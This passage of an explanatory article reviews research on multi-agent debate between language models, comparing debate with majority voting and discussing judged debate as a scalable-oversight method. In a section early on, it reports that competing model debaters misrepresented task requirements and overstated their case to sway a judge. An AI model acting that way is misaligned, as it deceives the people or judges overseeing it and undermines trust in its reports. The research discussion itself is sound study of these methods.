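# The limits of multi-agent debate between language models

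## What multi-agent debate is and what it is compared with

Multi-agent debate is any procedure in which several language models exchange answers or arguments before the procedure returns a final answer. Each agent is one running instance of a model. The agents may all run on the same model (homogeneous agents) or on different ones (heterogeneous agents). Even copies of one model can disagree, because language models generate text partly at random. Three copies given the same question often work through it in three different ways and sometimes reach three different answers. The proposal dates from 2018, and researchers have tried many designs since 2023. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) sorts these designs by who takes part, how the participants interact and how the debate reaches a decision.

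### Two uses of debate

In discussion-style debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds, and a vote or a summary gives the result. The aim is a better answer. In judged debate, debaters argue before a human or model judge, and the judge decides which answer is right. The aim is usually scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable system. Some systems built only to improve answers also let a judge pick the most convincing argument, and *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) groups systems by whether they do this. Grouping them by aim is still more useful, because the aim determines what an experiment has to measure.

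Results for discussion-style debate do not automatically hold for judged debate, or the reverse. A discussion-style experiment measures how often the group's final answer is right, and its agents usually start with the same information, the question. A judged experiment measures how often the judge picks the right side, and the debaters often have information the judge lacks, such as a text the judge is not allowed to read. Even if three copies of a model gain nothing from reading one another's arithmetic, a judge may gain a good deal from hearing two people argue about a story that only they have read.

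Discussion prompts ask agents to take the others' answers into account, whereas judged debate rewards a debater for winning. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared both arrangements on spotting errors in model outputs. Competing debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and overstated their case to sway the judge, while agents seeking consensus let important disagreements drop.

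### The protocol of Du and colleagues

Much of the later work on discussion-style debate copies or varies a protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint in 2023.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it independently, with its reasoning.
2. A program copies the other agents' full responses into a new prompt for each agent. For arithmetic, the prompt introduces them as "recent/updated opinions from other agents" and asks for an updated answer.
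3. Each agent writes a revised response. Steps 2 and 3 together make one round, and the program can repeat them.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

Nobody assigns the agents sides, and there is no judge. Du and colleagues count the agents' independent answers as "round 1", so their "two rounds" include only one exchange.

One of their arithmetic questions asks for 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which is 246. Suppose that three agents take it through one exchange, with these invented answers:

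| Agent | First answer | Answer after the exchange | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 246 | 246 | none |
| B | 246 | 486 | subversion |
| C | 486 | 246 | correction |

At first, Agent C adds 12 and 15 before multiplying by 21, which leads to 486. After reading the others' working, it multiplies first and gets 246. Such a change from a wrong answer to a right one is called a correction. Agent B reads C's original, neatly laid-out working and switches from 246 to 486, which is a subversion. The vote is two to one for 246, as it would have been without the debate, which doubled the number of model calls. If B had switched and C had kept its wrong answer, the debate would have turned a correct majority into a wrong one.

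An exchange improves the result only where it turns a wrong or split vote into a right one. On another question from Du and colleagues, 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, two agents first answered 269 and 369, then both moved to the correct 275, which no vote on their first answers could have produced. Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In the experiments of *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), it always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

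### The original results

Du and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023, with three agents and one exchange. They compared debate with a single agent, a single agent asked to check its own answer, and a majority vote over six independent answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions. For the biographies, the model wrote facts about computer scientists, and ChatGPT checked them against facts from Wikipedia. In the first chess task, a chess engine scores the quality of the model's suggested move, and the second task measures how often the move is legal.

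| Task | Single agent | Self-check | Vote over six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality (score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Chess move validity (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but several of its margins over voting are small for the size of the test. The GSM8K and MMLU tests used 100 questions each, so the four-point lead on GSM8K is four problems, about one standard error. Du and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison on two further sets of problems and found leads of five and eight points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. With GPT-4, debate scored 88% on MMLU, compared with 84% for voting. On MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, debate scored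 56% and voting 45%. In a small trial that paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard solved 11 alone, and the two solved 17 together.

In one of their side experiments, agents saw only the others' final answers, without the reasoning, and MMLU accuracy fell from 71.1% to 63.0%, no better than a single agent. This suggests that the gain came from the content of the arguments, at least for that model and test. Changing the prompt wording to slow agreement between the agents also produced better final answers on GSM8K. In some of the printed debates, all the agents end up agreeing on a wrong answer.

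These are historical figures. The models involved are more than three years old, and current ones solve most such problems unaided.

### Debate before a judge

Judged debate is the older idea. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how people could train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. They proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that he or she can assess, rather than consider everything for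 and against the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a false statement has a flaw somewhere and the opponent benefits from exposing it. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training by self-play should lead towards it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter and support it with an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

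In this scheme, debate is mainly a way to train the agents. After training, they can answer without debating, whereas Du and colleagues' agents debate every question and do not learn from the debates.

### The baselines

Whether debate "works" depends on the method it is compared with. The weakest baseline is a single answer that a model gives without showing any working.

In a step-by-step answer, or chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning first. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted this by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on the simpler MultiArith problems. The phrase did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. A debate whose agents reason step by step will therefore look impressive on mathematics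 when compared with an answer given without reasoning, even if the exchange between agents contributes nothing. Du and colleagues avoided this problem on GSM8K by having the single agent explain its reasoning too.

Self-consistency samples several step-by-step answers from the same model and takes the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers, which raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method is meant to work because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. A program must be able to tell whether two answers match, so the table above has no voting score for biographies.

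Majority voting takes the most common of several independent answers, from one model or from many, with no exchange between them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) define it in *Debate or Vote* as a debate with zero rounds. The first answers in any discussion-style debate therefore provide a voting baseline, which uses less compute than the debate because it stops before the exchange. A stricter test adds answers to the vote until it uses as much compute as the debate. Du and colleagues partly did this when they compared a vote among six agents with a debate among three.

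*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, the usual baseline for judged debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of two answers and has a 50% chance of being assigned the correct one. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge has the same amount to read. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs, because a model trained this way learns to sound right if the raters cannot tell true from false. Comparing debate with consultancy measures the effect of adding an opponent.

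*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls consultancy a probably weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and this lowers the judge's accuracy. Direct question-answering, where the judge decides without help, is harder to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds a finer comparison called double consultancy. The judge reads a speech for each side, but neither speaker has seen the other's, so any further gain from a real debate must come from refutation.

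### Why the budget must be equal

If three agents answer twice each, the model runs six times. Comparing that with one run mixes the effect of the exchange with the effect of the extra runs, which can help even without communication. For example, if three independent answers are each right with probability 0.7, at least two of them are right with probability 0.784. Whether debate appears to help can therefore depend on what it is compared with. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate beat a single agent by 6.6 points on MMLU across 23 models but had no lead over nine independent samples. In other cases, debate keeps its lead. *MADIAVE* (2025), on a task of inferring product attributes, reports 87.91% for debate, 86.69% for a vote with the same ten calls and 85.68% for a single run.

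"Equal" can mean several things. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, count model calls, money, or tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and they favour tokens. For models that reason at length before replying, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, equalise the tokens spent on that reasoning. The unit matters because debating agents must read one another's messages, while independent voters read only the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as one debate:

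*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of times each one answers, and *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of question and answer. The first term counts the agents' own questions and answers, and the second counts the messages they read from one another. In the main set-up of Du and colleagues (*K* = 3, *T* = 2), the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 6*r* independent answers, or nine if question and answer are equally long. They compared it with a vote among six answers, which matched the debate in calls and, on arithmetic, roughly in text written, but not in text read. They also compared a debate between ten agents with one exchange to a vote among fifty answers. The debate won by four points on each of three tasks, but it used as many tokens as 65 independent answers, again assuming that question and answer are equally long.

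Debate and a baseline can't be matched exactly on every measure of compute, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that depends on the direction of the claim. To show that the exchange between agents brought no gain, it is enough that a baseline did at least as well as debate while using no more compute. To show a gain, debate must beat a baseline that used at least as much. By this rule, the original results support a gain over voting when the number of calls is equal, but they don't settle whether there is a gain when total tokens are equal.

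These comparisons have led to three views of discussion-style debate. Du and colleagues argue that agents correct errors by examining one another's reasoning, and can therefore reach answers that none of them started with. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the vote over independent answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the rules, which can reward agents for winning, for agreeing or for supplying evidence that the others missed.

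## The view that voting, not debate, produces the gains

Sceptics of discussion-style debate argue that most of the improvement comes from voting over the agents' answers, and that the exchange between the agents uses more compute but improves the results little.

### An early test with equal numbers of answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the GSM8K experiment of Du and colleagues. They kept the prompt, the three agents and a version of GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100. They compared each debate with self-consistency over the same number of answers.

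| Answers generated | Self-consistency (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one exchange) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two exchanges) |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, so a vote over three answers already produced most of the debate's gain. The first exchange of debate then raised accuracy by 0.7 points and the second lowered it by 0.2, while adding six more independent answers to the vote raised it by 5.7. The two-point gap between voting and debate at six answers could be luck, but the gap at nine answers, about 69 problems, is unlikely to be. The comparison also favored debate, which used more tokens for the same number of answers.

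Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is a way to reach "consistency" across several answers, with the model itself counting the votes. Their other experiments offer a possible reason. When they asked GPT-3.5 to review its own GSM8K solutions, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews. When they used the known answers to stop the review as soon as a solution was right, accuracy rose to 84.3%. The model could produce better solutions but could not tell which ones to keep, and it may have similar trouble judging solutions from another copy of itself. These results are from 2023 and concern models far behind current ones.

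### Debate against its own first answers

Choi and colleagues made the sceptics' fullest case. They tested five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, then five on Llama3.1-8B, both small open models, in three layouts. In the decentralised layout, which Du and colleagues also used, every agent reads all the others' answers. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of them. In the centralised layout, one agent collects the answers and writes the update. Debates ran for two, three or five rounds of exchange, and the baseline was a vote over the five first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

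| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Decentralised, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.77 / 71.12 / 70.50 | 69.29 / 67.88 / 67.61 |
| Sparse, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.30 / 72.18 / 71.60 | 69.90 / 67.91 / 67.52 |
| Centralised, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.51 / 66.09 / 66.72 | 60.94 / 60.53 / 56.70 |
| Vote over the first answers | 76.91 | 72.42 |

Voting beat all nine debates on both models. It also needs only five model calls, while a debate in which five agents answer once and revise twice needs fifteen.

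Choi and colleagues' own averages contradict their claim that debate "consistently outperforms the single-agent baseline". Six of the nine Qwen debates scored below a single agent, as did all three centralised Llama debates. More rounds usually lowered scores.

The results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. The scores below are for Qwen with the best debate layout. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF asks which of two responses people found more helpful or less harmful.

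| Benchmark (questions) | Single agent (%) | Decentralised debate, 2 rounds (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| MMLU professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| MMLU formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |

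All of voting's lead with Qwen comes from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate averages 70.3% and voting 69.1%, though the margins on single benchmarks are only a few questions. The sceptics have firmer support from Llama's results, where voting also beat two-round decentralised debate on medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and led by 1.4 points on average outside mathematics. For Qwen, then, voting clearly wins on calculation, but elsewhere fifteen calls seem to have done about as well as five.

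In the few tests on stronger models, voting and debate scored about the same. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents, voting led by a point on arithmetic, debate led by less than a point on CommonsenseQA, and they tied on HellaSwag.

In debate experiments, a program has to extract the final answer from each agent's text, and it can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected format. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the answer in a fixed format at the end, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and voting only 67.0%. Part of the gain that earlier studies credited to debate may therefore have come from agents copying one another's answer format, or from some other side effect that made their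 answers easier to extract.

### Why counting answers gains nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why the exchange adds so little. They represent an agent's belief as a set of positive numbers, or counts, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts, and then draws its answer from those probabilities. The debate runs like this:

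1. All agents start with the same counts and answer independently.
2. Each agent reads the answers, its own included, and adds one to the count of an answer for every agent that gave it.
3. Each agent answers again from its new counts, and the process can repeat.

Take three agents and a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. A vote of three is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

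0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8% before the agents exchange any answers. When the agents then read the three answers and update, each agent's counts rise from a total of 5 to 8, and four outcomes are possible.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts, right and wrong | New belief | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
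| 0 | 0.064 | 3 and 5 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5 and 3 | 0.625 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6 and 2 | 0.750 | 0.844 |

The expected belief is the sum of each new belief multiplied by its probability: 0.024 + 0.144 + 0.270 + 0.162 = 0.600. The debate changes the agents' beliefs in every case, but the average stays the same. The same calculation for the last column gives 0.020 + 0.144 + 0.295 + 0.182, so a vote after the debate is right about 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than the vote before it.

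The result for belief does not depend on these numbers. Suppose an agent's counts add up to *A*, its belief is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from agents with the same belief. On average, *np* of those answers are right, so the agent's expected new belief is (*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*), which equals *p*. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The same equation applies in each later round, so more rounds do not change the expected belief.

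The theorem concerns belief, so the vote's accuracy can still change a little. In the example it falls because all three agents update on the same three answers. A lucky or unlucky first draw therefore affects them all, and the second vote pools less independent information than the first. If the counts start at 2 right and 3 wrong, the exchange instead raises the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. Either change is tiny compared with what the same number of calls could achieve without debate. The debate in the example uses six answers, and a plain vote over six independent answers, with a coin toss for ties, is right 68.3% of the time.

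According to a second theorem, if the right answer is the most probable one, even by a small margin, the chance that a vote finds it approaches certainty as the number of independent agents grows. This guarantee applies only to large groups, and needs more than fifty agents when there are two possible answers and a belief of 0.6 in the right one. Voting amplifies a wrong answer just as readily when that answer is the most probable one.

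### What the counting model leaves out

The theorem is correct, but what it shows about real debates depends on its premises. Its proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, as in the sparse layout, generally do not. Choi and colleagues argue only that ring debates stay close to a martingale in practice.

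A more serious limitation is that agents in the model count answers and ignore reasons. An agent adds one to its count whether another agent has given a flawless proof or made a lucky guess. The model therefore cannot refute Du and colleagues, whose case for debate rests on the reasoning that agents exchange. It shows only that debate does not tend towards the truth if the content of the arguments makes no difference. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same model and lists as a limitation that it reduces belief updates to "simple counting".

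Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *When Debate Helps* that reasons do make a difference. They took saved debates in which the agents' first answers included both a right and a wrong one. From the agents' messages they built pairs of correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, and removed every mention of the answer itself. They then measured how each argument changed the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, on graduate-level science questions and a corrected version of MMLU.

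In all four combinations, the model gave the right answer higher odds after the correct argument than after the incorrect one. Even the smallest average difference corresponds to odds about seven times as high. An agent that only counted answers would have shown no difference, because there were no answers to count. The result fits the side experiment by Du and colleagues, in which accuracy fell when agents saw only one another's final answers.

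Sensitivity to reasons does not guarantee a gain, since a persuasive wrong argument can also move an agent. But it does mean that neutrality has to be tested, and the result seems to depend on the model. When Zhao and colleagues followed ordinary debates round by round, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over the vote on its first answers, much as the theorem predicts, while Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of that vote under the same protocol.

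Several authors have changed the premise and reached the opposite result. Zhu and colleagues let agents give more weight to answers stated with higher confidence. If confident answers are right more often, expected belief in the right answer rises. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each agent's own critique of the debate, and belief again rises if training makes that critique favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale theorem alongside an earlier result that treats debate as inference about an underlying concept. In that result, a response that strongly fits the true concept makes other agents more likely to be right in the next round, and debate can beat a majority vote. These theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good answer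 when they read one.

The measurements also depart from neutrality in the other direction. Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of individual Qwen and Llama agents over five rounds and called the curves "essentially flat". They are essentially flat on several benchmarks, and a more direct test supports the claim. The team repeated the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same starting point and compared average accuracy before and after that round. In all six comparisons, the two averages were within about two points of each other.

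On arithmetic, by contrast, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time, but the plotted curve begins at 54.0% and settles near 49%. The curve must begin after the first exchange, because the vote among five independent answers was right 99% of the time, which would hardly be possible if each answer were right only 54% of the time. The flat curve therefore leaves out the largest change, a fall of about 27 points. GSM8K shows the same pattern, with 87.1% for a single agent, 77.4% after one exchange and about 73% from then on. On formal logic, the curve itself falls from 49.4% to 40.5%.

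The theorem does not explain the most striking result in the sceptics' own data. The accuracy of Qwen's vote on arithmetic fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds of debate, whereas an exchange in the counting model lowers a vote's accuracy by only a fraction of a point. The agents abandoned right answers far more often than wrong ones, which is worse for debate than the neutrality that the theorem describes. They may have conformed to the other agents, or the longer prompts may have confused a small model. The size of the loss may therefore be specific to these models and prompts. In the original experiment, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on very similar questions.

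### Protecting right answers

If debate fails because corrections and subversions cancel out, a rule that prevents subversion should help. Choi and colleagues tested three such rules with Qwen2.5-7B. The first is an oracle that freezes an agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it is correct, which requires information no real system would have. The other two rules use the majority answer in place of the correct one. Under the Conformist rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority of the previous round. Under the Follower rule, an agent adopts that majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers afresh. The averages below are for five rounds in the decentralised layout.

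| Procedure | Average over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.84 |
| Conformist | 75.24 |
| Follower | 75.77 |
| Vote over the first answers | 76.91 |
| Oracle | 82.89 |

The oracle beats voting by six points, and on formal logic it raises debate's score from 50.0% to 68.3%. Choi and colleagues read this as an upper limit on what a bias towards correct answers could achieve, but the limit is probably too high. An agent that changes its answer at random will eventually reach the right one, and the oracle then keeps it. This matters most on HH-RLHF, which has only two options and where the oracle reaches 59.7%, compared with 48.7% for voting. Some of the oracle's gain comes from repeated attempts checked by a perfect grader, which would also help a single agent.

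The two realistic rules recover most of the accuracy that ordinary debate had lost, chiefly on arithmetic, where it rises from 67% to about 90%, but neither is as accurate as the vote it imitates. Both rules work by making the debate more like a vote, so their success is better evidence for the sceptics' view than for debate.

### Later comparisons

Before testing their own improvements, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two models with five agents and five rounds. Voting beat ordinary debate on five of eight benchmarks with Qwen and on six of eight with Llama. Debate did better with both models on the two hardest benchmarks, formal logic and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 62 datasets, they similarly found that debate tended to help more where the model's accuracy was low. Hard questions leave more wrong majorities to overturn, and even the counting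 model allows a very small gain in that situation.

Two further studies from 2026 hold the budget equal in different ways. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limits every method to 960 written tokens per question. It compares a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, using two models of about eight billion parameters. MuSiQue consists of questions that require several facts in sequence.

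| Model and benchmark | Single answer (%) | Vote over three (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first in one of four cases, where it also produced far more text than voting did. In the last row, voting over three sampled answers did much worse than using a single answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that they set the sampling randomness too high for arithmetic.

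In their breakdown of Llama's MuSiQue answers, debate's lead came from the 74 questions on which the three votes all differed. Debate corrected 16 of these answers and spoiled 2. A vote is of little use when every answer is different, so debate helped mainly where voting was weakest. On the other 226 questions, where at least two votes agreed, debate made many changes but spoiled four more answers than it corrected. These changes nearly cancelled out, much as the martingale theorem would suggest.

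Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave each agent a fixed number of tokens to cover both reading and writing. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tokens, the question takes up 100 and each message from another agent takes up 200. An agent in a group of four then has 300 tokens left for its own reasoning, while an independent voter has 900. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 matched settings. Debate did significantly better in only 0.5% of them, or about five, which is fewer than chance would usually produce if the two methods were equally good.

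The experiment's design explains part of this result. The gap between debate and voting was widest when tokens were scarce and nearly disappeared when they were plentiful, so a user who can use long inputs has little reason to expect debate to do worse than voting. But debate did not overtake voting even then, which is enough to support the sceptics' main claim.

The best recent evidence against this view comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared a vote over 20 answers with a debate among four agents that used the same number of model calls. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.79% and voting 71.58% over eight question sets. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions on moral topics, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. Debate averaged 68% on the same 60 questions in five later runs, so the score is unstable. With OLMo3-7B, debate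 led by 1.9 points over all eight sets, although voting did better on both sets of competition mathematics. Matching the number of calls also doesn't account for the extra text that debating agents process. The results show that ordinary debate can at least keep up with a much larger vote on some newer models. The experiments with Qwen2.5 and Llama3.1 gave little reason to expect this.

Even a clear win over majority voting would not prove that agents need to communicate, because a better way of combining independent answers can recover some of what a majority vote misses. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) independently sampled 128 answers per question from a small Qwen model and divided them into 16 groups. The more a group's members agreed, the more of its vote the group kept, and it passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder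 version of MMLU, this method scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups.

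## The view that debate works when its rules and participants are right

Defenders of discussion-style debate accept that ordinary debate often does no better than a vote and sometimes does worse than a single agent. But they argue that most experiments paired copies of the same model under rules that encourage the wrong behaviour, and that debate between different models under better rules can achieve more.

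### Early cases for disagreement and for mixed models

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) tried to fix a weakness of self-review that they named "degeneration of thought". Once a model is confident of an answer, it produces no new ideas by reflecting on its own work, even if the answer is wrong. They added a second agent instructed to disagree and a judge that could end the debate after any round. One of their puzzles asks how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. GPT-3.5 answered three and kept that answer on review. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, which gives the correct answer, four.

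On 200 such counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5 alone scored 26.0%, self-consistency 29.5% and debate 37.0%. The task suits an agent that always objects, because the first answer is wrong about three times in four. In the paper's translation experiments, however, an instruction to disagree on every point did worse than a milder one.

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, changed the participants instead. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed each question for up to three rounds and stated how confident they were. The team's answer was the one with the greatest total weight:

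*â* = arg max*ₐ* Σ*ᵢ* *f*(*pᵢ*) · 1[*aᵢ* = *a*]

Here *aᵢ* is agent *i*'s answer, *pᵢ* is its stated confidence, and *f* recalibrates that confidence. One agent with a weight of 0.8 outvotes two with weights of 0.3 each. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the mixed team scored 79.0% and three copies of ChatGPT scored 72.2%. The weights mattered less than the mix of models, since a plain vote without confidence estimates still scored 77.7%.

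The mixed team's weighted vote was right 74.3% of the time before the discussion and 79.0% after two rounds, so the discussion seems to have improved accuracy beyond what voting alone achieved. However, the gain is about five questions in a sample of 100, and the main self-consistency baseline sampled only ChatGPT. A vote over more answers from all three models might have done as well without discussion.

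### How much two models could gain from each other

Chen and colleagues offer the most developed defence of this view. They tested pairs of models on RealMistake, a benchmark for spotting errors in another model's output. The debaters see an instruction and a response, and must decide whether the response contains an error. The main tests use 140 responses from a 2023 version of GPT-4 for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contain an error.

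Different models often make different mistakes on these items. Chen and colleagues imagined a perfect judge who always sides with whichever model is right, so that errors remain only where both models are wrong. Suppose one model makes 20 errors and another makes 25, with 10 errors in common. The judge would leave only those 10, half as many as the better model makes alone. Across the pairs and tasks they examined, the reduction ranged from 18% to 77% and was larger for models from different companies.

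This is an upper limit, and it is easy to raise because one side is right whenever there is a disagreement on a yes-or-no question. Even two coin flips would look promising by this measure, because each is wrong half the time but both are wrong only a quarter of the time, so the perfect judge removes 50% of the errors. The range of 18% to 77% shows that the models' errors are partly independent, but not whether a debate can reveal which model is right.

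### Why competition and consensus can both fail

Chen and colleagues explain the failures of earlier debates by what the rules reward. In their model, *Y* is the true label (1 or 0), *X*₀ stands for the two debaters' first answers and reasons, and *m*_A and *m*_B are the messages they then write. An ideal judge adds up the evidence as log-odds:

Λ = Λ₀(*X*₀) + *l*_A + *l*_B, where *lᵢ* = log [*P*(*mᵢ* | *Y* = 1, *X*₀) / *P*(*mᵢ* | *Y* = 0, *X*₀)]

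The first term is the judge's view before the debate. A message changes that view only if the debater is more likely to write it under one label than the other. Suppose the judge is undecided and label 1 means the response contains an error. A message that is three times as likely when there is an error raises the judge's probability of an error from 50% to 75%. If the debater is equally likely to write the message in either case, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and an ideal judge ignores the message however forceful it sounds.

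In competitive debate, each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side. That payoff does not depend on which side is right, and sending a message costs nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the debate as cheap talk, a type of game that the economists Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. Cheap-talk games have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters argue the same way whatever the truth is, the judge ignores them, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. Write *R*(*Z*) for the lowest error rate a judge can reach from the information *Z*. The first proposition is then:

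*V*_competitive = *R*(*X*₀)

*V*_competitive is the best judge's error rate when the debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for that judge. The proposition is therefore a worst-case result. Competition alone does not guarantee an improvement over reading the two first answers, but other equilibria can still be informative. Chen and colleagues cite judged-debate experiments, including *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which competing debaters helped the judge.

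The result also assumes cheap talk, meaning that the judge cannot verify what the debaters say. If the judge can check a quotation or a step in a proof, a debater on the wrong side cannot make every argument that an honest one can. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on this kind of asymmetry, which the cheap-talk model leaves out.

In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters' payoff is the probability that they end up agreeing. The model represents this as a filter, Φ, which keeps only the parts of the messages *M* that both debaters accept. The second proposition is:

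*R*(*X*₀, Φ(*M*)) ≥ *R*(*X*₀, *M*)

An ideal judge cannot do better with part of a transcript than with all of it, and does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have reversed the verdict. Some real judges, however, may do better without misleading passages.

For their alternative, collaborative debate, Chen and colleagues define the payoff as the information that a message adds about the right answer, *I*(*Y*; *mᵢ* | *X*₀, earlier messages). The third proposition says that the resulting error rate is at most *R*(*X*₀), and strictly lower if the messages carry any information. Together the propositions give an ordering:

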